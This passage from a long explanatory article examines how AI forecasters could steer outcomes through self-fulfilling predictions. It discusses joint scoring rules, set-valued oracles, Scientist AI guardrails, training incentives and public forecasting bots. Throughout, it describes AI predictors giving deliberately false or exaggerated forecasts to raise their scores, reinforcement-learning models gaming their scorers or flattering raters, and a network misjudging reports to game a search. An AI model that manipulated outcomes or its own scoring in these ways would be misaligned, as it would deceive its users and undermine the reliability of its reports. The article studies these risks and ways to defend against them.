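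| Predictor A | Predictor B | Hospital's choice | A's own score | B's own score | A's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | Care | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% | No care | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 20% | Care | −0.445 | 0.68 | −1.125 |
| 10%, 20% | 90%, 20% | No care | −0.46 | 0.82 | −1.28 |

When both predictors make the same false prediction, the outcome is more predictable, but neither gains because their scores cancel out. Either could then gain 1.125 by predicting truthfully about care, so the shared false prediction is unstable. A predictor that makes the worse option look good also loses, because the hospital chooses that option and the outcome reveals the error.

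The algebra shows why steering no longer pays. If the predictors report a and b for the chosen option, and the true probability is q, predictor A's joint score is

2(b − q)² − 2(a − q)².

The uncertainty term 2q(1 − q) appears in both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference in accuracy.

Hudson proves that with two or more equally informed predictors, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes their preferred action and receives an honest forecast for it. In an equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this result. Forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong, though the predictors have no reason to falsify them. The decision maker can handle a long list of options by repeatedly comparing one half of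 the list with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

If the two predictors don't have equal information, one can gain by giving a false forecast that steers the decision towards the option its rival predicts less accurately. Suppose patients have a 50% chance of dying without care and a 20% chance with it, but predictor B wrongly believes the chances are 30% without care and 35% with it. If A is honest, the hospital provides care and A earns 0.045. If A instead claims that 35% would die with care, the hospital withholds it and A earns 0.08, because B's forecast for patients without care is further from the truth. Hudson names unequal information as the main open theoretical question, and suggests that it matters less when both forecasts come from the same model.

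Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with better forecasts. Hudson let the gradient run through the decision so that training included the influence term that ordinary gradient descent leaves out.

The first experiment compared this training with two zero-sum versions. One trained the network against a frozen copy of itself, and the other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts. The network trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. However, its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early.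 Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving, and the differences from the network without zero-sum scoring were statistically significant.

The second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer decisions. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with cutting the gradient that ran through the decision. The version that trained against a frozen copy worked about as well as cutting the gradient, because when both forecasts are identical, the joint score is zero whatever the decision maker does, and the influence term vanishes. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than cutting the gradient, and the difference was significant.

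Developers who can cut the gradient may therefore gain little from joint scoring unless the two forecasts differ. Joint scoring could matter more in reinforcement learning, where there is no such gradient to cut, but neither experiment tested that case.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He worries that an oracle with several self-fulfilling answers has to choose one. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number true, so the oracle's choice among them helps to decide the company's future.

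Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. Readers may settle on any part of the set and act as if that were the whole answer. The set must contain every probability that could then result, and no others. If the set only had to contain the true chance after people read it, the oracle would still have to choose between {10%} and {90%}, which both meet that requirement. The useless answer "between 0% and 100%" would always meet it too.

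The smallest such set can be built step by step. In Heitzig's example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle gives no answer, so 40% goes into the set. Announcing 40% alone would lower the chance to about 31%, so 31% goes in too. Readers could now settle on 31% alone, which leads to about 23%, or on both numbers, which leads to about 27%. The process continues until no part of the set leads to a new value. The set also includes any values that the numbers approach without reaching.

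This is called the least fixed point because any set that meets the condition must contain 40%, therefore 31%, and so on through everything the process has added. Heitzig uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections of sets, to prove that a least fixed point always exists. The proof does not require the audience's response to be continuous, so it covers cases like the evacuation example, where no single forecast is correct. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

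For the founder, the set contains every probability from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because the process starts below 80% and never crosses it. Such a set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers intervals. The interval runs from the chance of success without an answer to the fixed point that repeated refitting would reach from there, provided that higher forecasts never lower the chance of success and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single value within it.

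For the bank, this gives 10% to 20% if the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, and 70% to 90% if it is 70%. The 20% and 70% are the counterfactual oracle's answers, and the 10% and 90% are self-fulfilling forecasts. The oracle has nothing to choose under this rule, but the rule isn't designed to find the outcome that depositors would prefer. If they are given 70% to 90%, they never learn that a forecast of 10% would also have come true. Heitzig's alternative is the smallest set that includes all the self-fulfilling answers. For the founder, this runs from 10% to 90%, which is even-handed but gives her very little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

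Heitzig also leaves open how the oracle would learn what happens after reports it never publishes. His design uses a network to predict the outcome of each hypothetical report, and a separate search to find the set. Unpublished reports, like the hospital's rejected options, produce no outcomes for the network to learn from. Heitzig specifies that no gradient should run back through the search. If reinforcement learning rewarded the network for its accuracy on published reports, the network might get more reward by misjudging other reports so that the search chose one with a predictable outcome.

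### Scientist AI

Heitzig offers his method as an addition to Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The programme aims to build a powerful system that predicts without wanting anything. Its earlier paper was *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the system's safety.

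Before training, a process called contextualisation takes a large collection of text and measurements and separates facts from things people have said. A post claiming that a bank is insolvent would be recorded as a claim made by a certain person on a certain date, leaving open whether the bank is insolvent. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given all this evidence and some starting assumptions. The separation is meant to let the Predictor learn about human goals and deceptions without imitating them.

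Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it depends only on the fixed data and the starting assumptions. The Predictor's published answers must not produce new training signals, and the effects of those answers must not influence which future Predictors the developers select. In the bank example, the Predictor would never receive the higher score that follows a forecast of 100%, so training would not reinforce that forecast.

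Bengio and colleagues draw on earlier work on counterfactually disconnecting an oracle from its effects, but they also want the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, comparing the odds of harm from releasing the answer with the odds from withholding it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the system permits this only if the predicted consequences fall within set safety limits.

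The same check could catch a dangerous forecast. If a bank has a 20% chance of a run without a forecast, the odds are 1 to 4. Announcing a 100% chance makes the odds 70 times as high, about 17.5 to 1, so a guardrail that counted a bank run as harm would probably block the announcement. When several answers would each be consistent with their own effects, Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold use his least fixed point to choose among them, though he notes that a Scaffold releases one answer and his method produces a set.

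Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It may also offer less protection against a single self-fulfilling forecast, because that could take only two errors: an exaggerated probability and too low an estimate of the harm from publishing the forecast.

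The paper sets out requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, so the argument concerns a system that nobody has fully specified yet. Consequence-invariance could also be hard to maintain in a commercial product. If a company kept using only the versions with the best forecasting records, it would be selecting Predictors partly for how their forecasts had affected the world.

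## What language-model training rewards

Most kinds of language-model training could not reward a forecast for its effect on readers. Training can do so only if the score depends on something the output influenced, the influence occurs within the episode that the score covers, and the learning algorithm can credit the output for that influence. Ordinary gradient descent fails the last condition because it treats the outcome as a constant.

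| Training | What decides the score | Has the output influenced it? | Within the episode? | Can the learner exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | The next word of an existing text | No | – | No |
| Imitating example replies | The next word of the example | No | – | No |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | A rater's opinion of the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, by pleasing the rater |
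| Reinforcement learning on past questions | An outcome that came before training | No | – | No |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions, forecasts kept private | An outcome that comes after the forecast | No, unless the forecast leaks | – | No |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions, forecasts published | An outcome that comes after readers react | Yes, if they react | Yes | Yes, if each forecast has its own outcome |
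| Retraining on data that earlier models influenced | Text and outcomes that earlier versions helped to shape | Only earlier versions have | No | Only if developers select among versions |

Reinforcement learning from ratings meets all three conditions, but the reply affects its reward by influencing the rater. A rater who reads that a bank has a 90% chance of failing can judge whether the reply is clear and plausible, but the reward is set before anyone knows whether the bank failed. This may teach a model to flatter or persuade, but it doesn't reward a forecast for making itself true. Models trained by reinforcement learning also sometimes exploit flaws in the programs that score them, which is different from choosing self-fulfilling forecasts.

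### One step of pretraining

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "On Thursday the bank closed its doors", and the network has received everything up to and including "its". It gives "doors" a probability of 40% and spreads the rest over other words, so its log score is ln 0.40, or about −0.92. The algorithm then adjusts the settings so that "doors" would have received, say, 41%, which scores −0.89. Somebody wrote the sentence before the network made its prediction, so no prediction could have changed it.

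The network receives the word "doors" from the text at the next position, even if it gave "branches" a higher probability. Its predictions never become part of its input during pretraining, so it cannot steer a text towards a passage that is easy to predict. Training does shape the network's internal calculations at one position to help predict later words, but those calculations can't change the words either.

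The network's predictions also don't change how often "doors" follows openings like this one, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules holds and exaggeration lowers the average score.

Pretraining can still teach a network how readers react to forecasts, because the training text includes reports of bank runs, market panics and misjudged election polls. The expert in the bank example needed that knowledge to find the best-scoring report. A pretrained network may have some of that knowledge, although training never rewarded the network for using it on its own readers.

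### What past data leave open

Training on past data doesn't penalise a model for exploiting its influence either, because none of the examples contains an outcome that the model's own prediction affected. Several rules that would produce very different predictions in public use can therefore earn the same training score. Rubi and Johannes argue that this leaves the model's later behaviour undetermined.

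Suppose three networks are trained on the records of thousands of banks. For a new bank, all three estimate a 20% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The newspaper then adds to their input that it will publish their answer. The first network still outputs 20%. The second outputs a probability that will still be correct after publication, which could be 10%, 60% or 90%. The third outputs the probability that gets the best log score, about 97%. A developer who checked only the networks' accuracy on past banks could not tell them apart.

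Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honest reporting rather than score-seeking. A network must estimate probabilities to do either, but a score-seeking network must also work out which report would score highest. On past data the honest report always scores highest, so this extra calculation does not improve the score, and training may favour the simpler rule of reporting honestly.

That argument is reasonable but allows for exceptions. A network could learn a general habit of searching for high-scoring answers because the habit helps with other tasks. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this as one of four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence, even if nobody trains it to. The others are selection by something other than gradient descent, such as commercial competition; development methods that don't use gradients; and the generalisation from past data that Rubi and Johannes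 describe. Designers could also build the search in deliberately, for instance by writing a program that compares candidate forecasts by expected score.

Past data also leave open whether a model cares about its accuracy at the time of the forecast or in hindsight, and whether it cares about one forecast or many. A model that cares about accuracy in hindsight would have a reason to make an old forecast come true if it later got a chance to affect the outcome. A model that cares about many forecasts could want as many easy questions as possible if it counts successes, or as few questions as possible if it counts errors. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training produces a model concerned only with the present forecast, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this.

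A developer could add training examples in which the forecast affects the outcome. Simple AI decision makers could read the model's forecasts and act on them in a simulation, and training could favour forecasts chosen without regard to their effects. But the model might learn to behave this way only in situations that resemble the simulation.

### What researchers expected in 2023

Rubi and Johannes also contributed to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of how people could safely use a very capable pretrained language model, assuming it predicts the world. The team compared pretraining to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events into web pages and then into training text. Given a prompt, the model treats the words as something the camera has recorded and predicts what would probably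 come next in a world where that was so. The team hoped to obtain useful research by asking for the text that capable human researchers would write.

They listed self-fulfilling prophecies among the major challenges. A model that predicts the future has to predict a world in which people consult predictive models, possibly including itself. It might cut off the resulting loop at some depth, or look for a forecast that would still be accurate once published. In their example, a model forecasts that a share price will fall, and the forecast leads people to sell, which makes the price fall. They did not assume that models would generally try to maximise accuracy, but thought it plausible enough to worry about, because a highly predictable world could be very bad for people.

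Hubinger and colleagues argued that relying on people to refuse to bring about a future that looks bad would favour predictable futures that only look good. It would also fail in the share example, where each investor who expects a fall does better by selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

The researchers doubted that the models of the time made real forecasts. When they asked GPT-3.5 for text from a future year, it tended to write from the standpoint of the present. An earlier OpenAI model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, although it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers believed only weakly that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. A model that did so would forecast poorly, but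 it would also rarely have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

As a remedy, they considered a version of the counterfactual oracle, but they were pessimistic about it when other predictive models exist. They preferred to ask about worlds without powerful AI systems, or about the past, which a forecast cannot influence.

All of these remedies require the model to remain a predictor after post-training. Hubinger and colleagues called this assumption the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". It holds that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model still predicts text, but under an added condition such as "a helpful assistant wrote this". If the hypothesis is false, reinforcement learning has turned the predictor into an agent with its own aims, and a carefully worded prompt gives no assurance about what those aims are. They thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.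 Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning much more heavily, including to train forecasters.

### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a date before the market closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, and its reward was a form of the quadratic score. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

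Every event had been decided before training began, so no forecast could affect one. The researchers also calculated the model's earnings from hypothetical bets on 1,265 test questions. Forecasts in two related projects could not affect outcomes either, because their questions were also about past events. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model makes several forecasts about a question and learns to prefer those closer to the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets a model search the web for evidence on more than 2,100 questions, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date.

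Turtel and colleagues found that a model exaggerated its forecasts even though it had no readers to influence. After training with one common algorithm, 39.3% of its forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. It also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards within the group, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

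Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model gives two answers, 10% and 0%. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and 0% scores better by 0.01. One time in ten it happens, and 10% scores better by 0.19. On average, 10% is ahead by 0.01. After the division, however, every win counts the same regardless of its size, so the algorithm strengthens the 0% answer nine times in ten, and the training signal is not proper even though the score is. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Ranking forecasts by closeness to the outcome, as in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, also discards the size of each error and could push a model in the same direction. Because training can produce overconfidence in this way, an overconfident forecast is poor evidence that a trained model is steering its readers.

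In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict events that had not happened yet. Each evening their system put 500 questions to a model, which searched the web and gave four separate answers to each. The next evening the system looked up the outcomes, scored the answers and used the scores to update the model. It discarded about a third of the questions because their outcomes were not available in time. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate.

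Here the outcome did come after the forecast, so influence was possible in principle. But the procedure Han and colleagues describe has no step that shows anyone a forecast before its outcome is known. The models learned only from hidden answers, as a counterfactual oracle does. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, they never trained on a question whose answer people might have read, so their training does not settle what they would do in public use. For many of the questions, a forecast could not have affected the outcome anyway, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F on a certain day.

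Organisations publish forecasts from AI systems, and a developer could feed the outcomes back into training. Whether this would reward steering depends on which forecasts the training algorithm compares. Suppose the newspaper's model gives four answers about one bank, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and the newspaper publishes one at random. The algorithm then scores all four against the same outcome. The bank-run function gives an average chance of a run of about 91% across the four possible publications, so 90% has the smallest expected error. If published forecasts make the bank more predictable, all four answers benefit equally and none gains an advantage, as with the two predictors in *Joint Scoring Rules*. If the algorithm uses raw score differences, this training moves towards an honest fixed point.

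Now suppose the newspaper covers four similar banks and publishes a different answer about each. Each forecast then has its own outcome, and the average penalties are 0.118, 0.090, 0.068 and 0.054. The forecast of 100% has the lowest penalty, so the algorithm strengthens it. The same would happen if the algorithm compared each reward with a typical reward from earlier questions. Two developers could therefore use the same scoring rule and audience, but only one would reward the model for causing bank runs.

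Some developers reward the quality of the research behind a forecast, judged against a written list of criteria, and ignore the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes such systems and points out that outcomes arrive late and are noisy, since a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. A forecast then gets no reward for coming true, but the model may learn to produce research that looks good to whoever applies the criteria.

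### Learning from earlier models

Influence can also return when developers train a new model on text that an older one helped to produce. Suppose people answer "yes" to some question half the time, and 30% of the new training text comes from the current model, which answers "yes" 70% of the time. A new model that matches this mixture answers "yes" 56% of the time. If the proportions stay the same, the next one answers "yes" 51.8% of the time. The models move back towards 50% because the rest of the text comes from people. If all of the text came from the current model, a new model that matched it would still answer "yes" 70% of the time.

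Selection can push the models further away. If a filter keeps confident answers twice as often as cautious ones, and each new model learns only from what the filter keeps, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. This happens because the models learn from a biased sample of their own output, not because any forecast has changed the world.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study systems of this kind in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They call them self-evolving because the current model guides how its future training data is generated and selected. In one of their experiments, a program called a router influences which responses the system collects to train the router's next version. They show that estimates of uncertainty based only on the latest round can be far too narrow, because chance errors from earlier rounds influence the data in later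 ones.

A model's forecasts can also change training data indirectly, when people act on them and the next model learns from reports of what happened. Training each new model then amounts to one round of refitting. This can cause the drift towards fixed points described earlier, but slowly, because each round requires a new model.

Pretraining does not reward the older model for any of this, since its own training ended before the new data existed. Hubinger and colleagues still warned that training a model on its own outputs raises the risk of self-fulfilling prophecies. If this training is repeated many times, an early model might predict what the final one will say, and that prediction could help determine which of several fixed points the process reaches.

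### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts according to their scores. The bank-run function would suit such an experiment. The experimenter would give a model evidence implying a 20% chance of a run on an invented bank if depositors see no forecast. The experimenter would also tell the model how depositors react to each possible forecast, and whether the newspaper will publish the model's answer or seal it.

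The crucial step is to change only the readers. In a mirrored version, reassuring forecasts have the strong effect that alarming ones had before, and the fixed points are 10%, 40% and 90%. The table shows what different forecasters would announce under the quadratic score.

| Forecaster | Sealed | Published | Published, mirrored readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards publication | 20% | 20% | 20% |
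| Wants to be correct after publication | 20% | 10%, 60% or 90% | 10%, 40% or 90% |
| Wants the best score | 20% | 100% | 0% |

A model might also choose only among honest forecasts but prefer the one that scores best. This preference would not show up with the original function, because forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score. Moving the lowest fixed point from 10% to 20% breaks the tie, since a forecast of 20% earns 0.68 and one of 90% earns 0.82. In the mirrored version of this function, the highest fixed point is 80% and the lowest is 10%, so a model with this preference would switch from 90% to 10%.

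A model might also announce 10% because it has learned to avoid harming depositors, so the experimenter should repeat the test with outcomes that don't matter to anyone, such as which of two doors a crowd will use. Some versions should mention the score without telling the model to maximise it, because a model that maximises the score when told to shows only that it can find the best-scoring forecast.

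These questions test how an existing model responds to a description of its readers. To find out what training produces, the experimenter could train three copies of a model on simulated banks without describing the readers. The first would learn from past outcomes, the second from live outcomes with sealed forecasts, and the third from live outcomes with published forecasts. Each copy would have its own bank. All three would then make published forecasts for new banks, given a description of the readers. If the first two copies adjusted their forecasts to the readers in the way that earns the best score, they would have learned to exploit an influence they never had in training. Rubi and Johannes say past data cannot exclude this possibility. Comparing the second and third copies would also separate steering from the ordinary overconfidence that Turtel and colleagues found.

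## AI forecasting bots in use

Language models already forecast real events in public tournaments and for paying customers. A forecasting bot is a program that gives a question and relevant research to one or more language models and turns their answers into a probability. Some developers use commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude unchanged, and others also use models they trained themselves.

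### From question to probability

Metaculus runs tournaments for bots and operates some of the simplest ones itself. Each of these combines one language model with a news search service and a fixed prompt, which Metaculus published with its analysis of a spring 2026 tournament. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and includes the question, the rules for resolving it, a news summary and the date. The model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome, and then give a probability. The prompt doesn't mention who will read the forecast or how they might react.

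The best bots do more research and combine several forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won that tournament, is described by its maker as running several searches in parallel, using AI models to examine the web pages that will settle the question, and combining the results of repeated runs. Another leading bot, built by the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

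Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a bot from the startup FutureSearch estimated the chance that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. Within two minutes, the bot had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave an estimate of 7%.

### Scores and standings

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as economic statistics and share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked Cassi's system first among the AI entries. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind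 were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. The Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

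ForecastBench also shows entrants a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much this helps. Without the price, the benchmark's own basic bots scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Much of a high score on these questions therefore comes from the traders who set the price.

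Metaculus scores forecasters by comparing their logarithmic scores on the same questions. Its spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, and ten paid professionals answered 99 of the questions. A team of leading bots finished 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the bots finished 20 points behind. But nine of the ten professionals individually had a higher total score than any bot.

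The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest mainly for people, but bots can enter without competing for prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. The people it beat were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covers only about four months.

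Some makers also bet on their bots' forecasts. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer at another startup, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The press covers such gains because they are spectacular, so they are weaker evidence of skill than the results of a tournament in which every entrant's score counts. Betting also gives a forecaster a direct stake in the event, which worried the economist in Demski's story about prediction markets.

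### Who sees a forecast in time to act on it

In the 2024 tournament, each question stayed open for 24 hours, and Metaculus hid the forecasts during that time so that people and bots could not copy each other. The forecasts could still influence the event itself, which might be weeks away when the question closed.

Other forecasts are public from the start. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, posted predictions by Preseen, FutureSearch and a third startup, Mantic, in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), together with each bot's reasoning. Paying customers see forecasts privately. A Preseen founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, and some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts when they trade. Mantic has also worked for the British government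 and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. These customers are the most likely to change an outcome because they buy forecasts to act on them, but outsiders can't see the forecasts they receive.

A bot can do well in any of these contests whether its forecasts influence events a great deal or not at all. Suppose a bot gives each of 1,000 proposed company mergers a 70% chance of going through, and 700 do. Its score is the same whether all 700 would have gone through anyway, or only 600 would have and the forecasts reassured enough investors to save another 100. If the forecasts had instead alarmed regulators, who then blocked 200 of the 700, the bot would look badly overconfident even though it had been right about what would happen without its forecasts.

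Rankings do not help, because the organisers score all entrants against the same outcome. If one bot's forecast changes an event, every entrant with a similar forecast benefits. Many tournament questions are also about outcomes that a forecast has little chance of influencing. One question in the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and a bot's estimate could hardly have changed the number.

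To exploit its readers, a bot would need to estimate how the outcome would change depending on which number it published. Current bots may be worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse at forecasting one event on the condition that another happened. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

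### Do human forecasters follow the models?

AI forecasts might also spread through people who consult a model before publishing their own prediction. If those people all use similar models, averaging their forecasts will no longer cancel out their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calls this an epistemic monoculture and looks for signs of it on Metaculus.

Spiro gave 568 questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a short prompt and no news search. A model's error on a question was the probability it gave minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this average. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and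 concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because the measure produces high correlations even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, each independently choosing a 40% or 60% chance of heads at random. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, since both forecasts are far too low whenever the coin lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

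To test whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast on each before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but it was also moving towards the correct answer as evidence arrived. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used models released after February 2023 in place of whatever people had consulted during ChatGPT's first two months.

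A separate comparison grouped questions by topic. If people were copying the models, the crowd should have increasingly overestimated the same kinds of events as the models did. The table shows how far the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes", in percentage points. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Topic | Models | Crowd before ChatGPT | Crowd after | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
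| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 | 19 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 | 8 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's pattern closely resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87, but afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text, and that Metaculus users may later have corrected for those biases.

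Five topics are too few to support much of this. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.92), and most of it comes from the eight technology questions in the later period. Without that topic, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after. The crowd's typical error on a single question was about 29 points, so an average over eight questions could easily be off by 10 points.

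The study therefore found no sign that the models had influenced the crowd, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Metaculus users also have less reason than most people to defer to a model, because their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model in the study. Even if they had copied the models, this would have shown only that the models influenced other forecasts, not that they influenced events.

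### Elections and hospitals

Researchers have better evidence about how people respond to election forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts can make a close race look settled. For example, a candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote has about an 84% chance of winning if vote-share forecasts typically miss by two points.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which these forecasts made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. In one experiment, described in Messing's summary of the same name, a national sample read about an invented race. Those who saw a candidate's chance of winning were much more certain of the result than those who saw the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. The forecasts also lowered turnout in simulated elections where participants had to pay to vote.

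Westwood and colleagues' evidence from a real election is weaker. In surveys about the 2016 presidential race, Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and confident people were less likely to report having voted. Forecasts may have caused some of that confidence, but many other things may have too. In *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed voters different polls during races for US governor. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but had little or no effect on turnout.

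If a forecast makes supporters of the leading candidate confident enough to stay at home, it makes the predicted win less likely. A small drop in turnout could reverse a very close result but would not change the winner of most elections. A forecast may therefore have a measurable effect on its readers but almost no effect on the event it predicts.

Medical predictions can have a much larger effect, because a single reader may control the outcome. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest if they expect no recovery, and the patient then dies. Suppose a statistical model gives certain patients a 10% chance of recovery when 30% would recover with continued treatment. If doctors continue treatment, the model's average squared error is 0.25, and the hospital may notice that something is wrong. If they withdraw treatment from all of these patients,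 nobody recovers and the error falls to 0.01, which makes a poor model look accurate.

Predictions that lead to successful treatment can instead look wrong. If a model correctly warns of an infection and doctors act in time to prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm. A hospital could keep predictions from affecting treatment by hiding the model's output from doctors for a random group of patients, as in the hidden-painkiller experiments. This would be hard to justify where showing doctors the prediction might save a life.

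### Publishing half the forecasts at random

Forecasting organisations could run a similar experiment with less risk. They would have a bot forecast every question, then choose at random whether to publish each forecast or seal it until the event. Counterfactual oracles are trained with the same kind of random choice, but the aim here is to compare outcomes between the published and sealed groups.

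Publication might make some events more likely and others less likely, and these effects would cancel out if the experimenters only counted events. Before the draw, they should record a reference probability for each question, such as a market price, and note whether the bot's forecast is above or below it. A question counts as a hit if the forecast was above the reference and the event happened, or if the forecast was below it and the event didn't happen. The bot's skill raises the share of hits equally in both halves, so if publication makes forecasts come true, the published half will have a larger share of hits.

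The number of questions needed in each half is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

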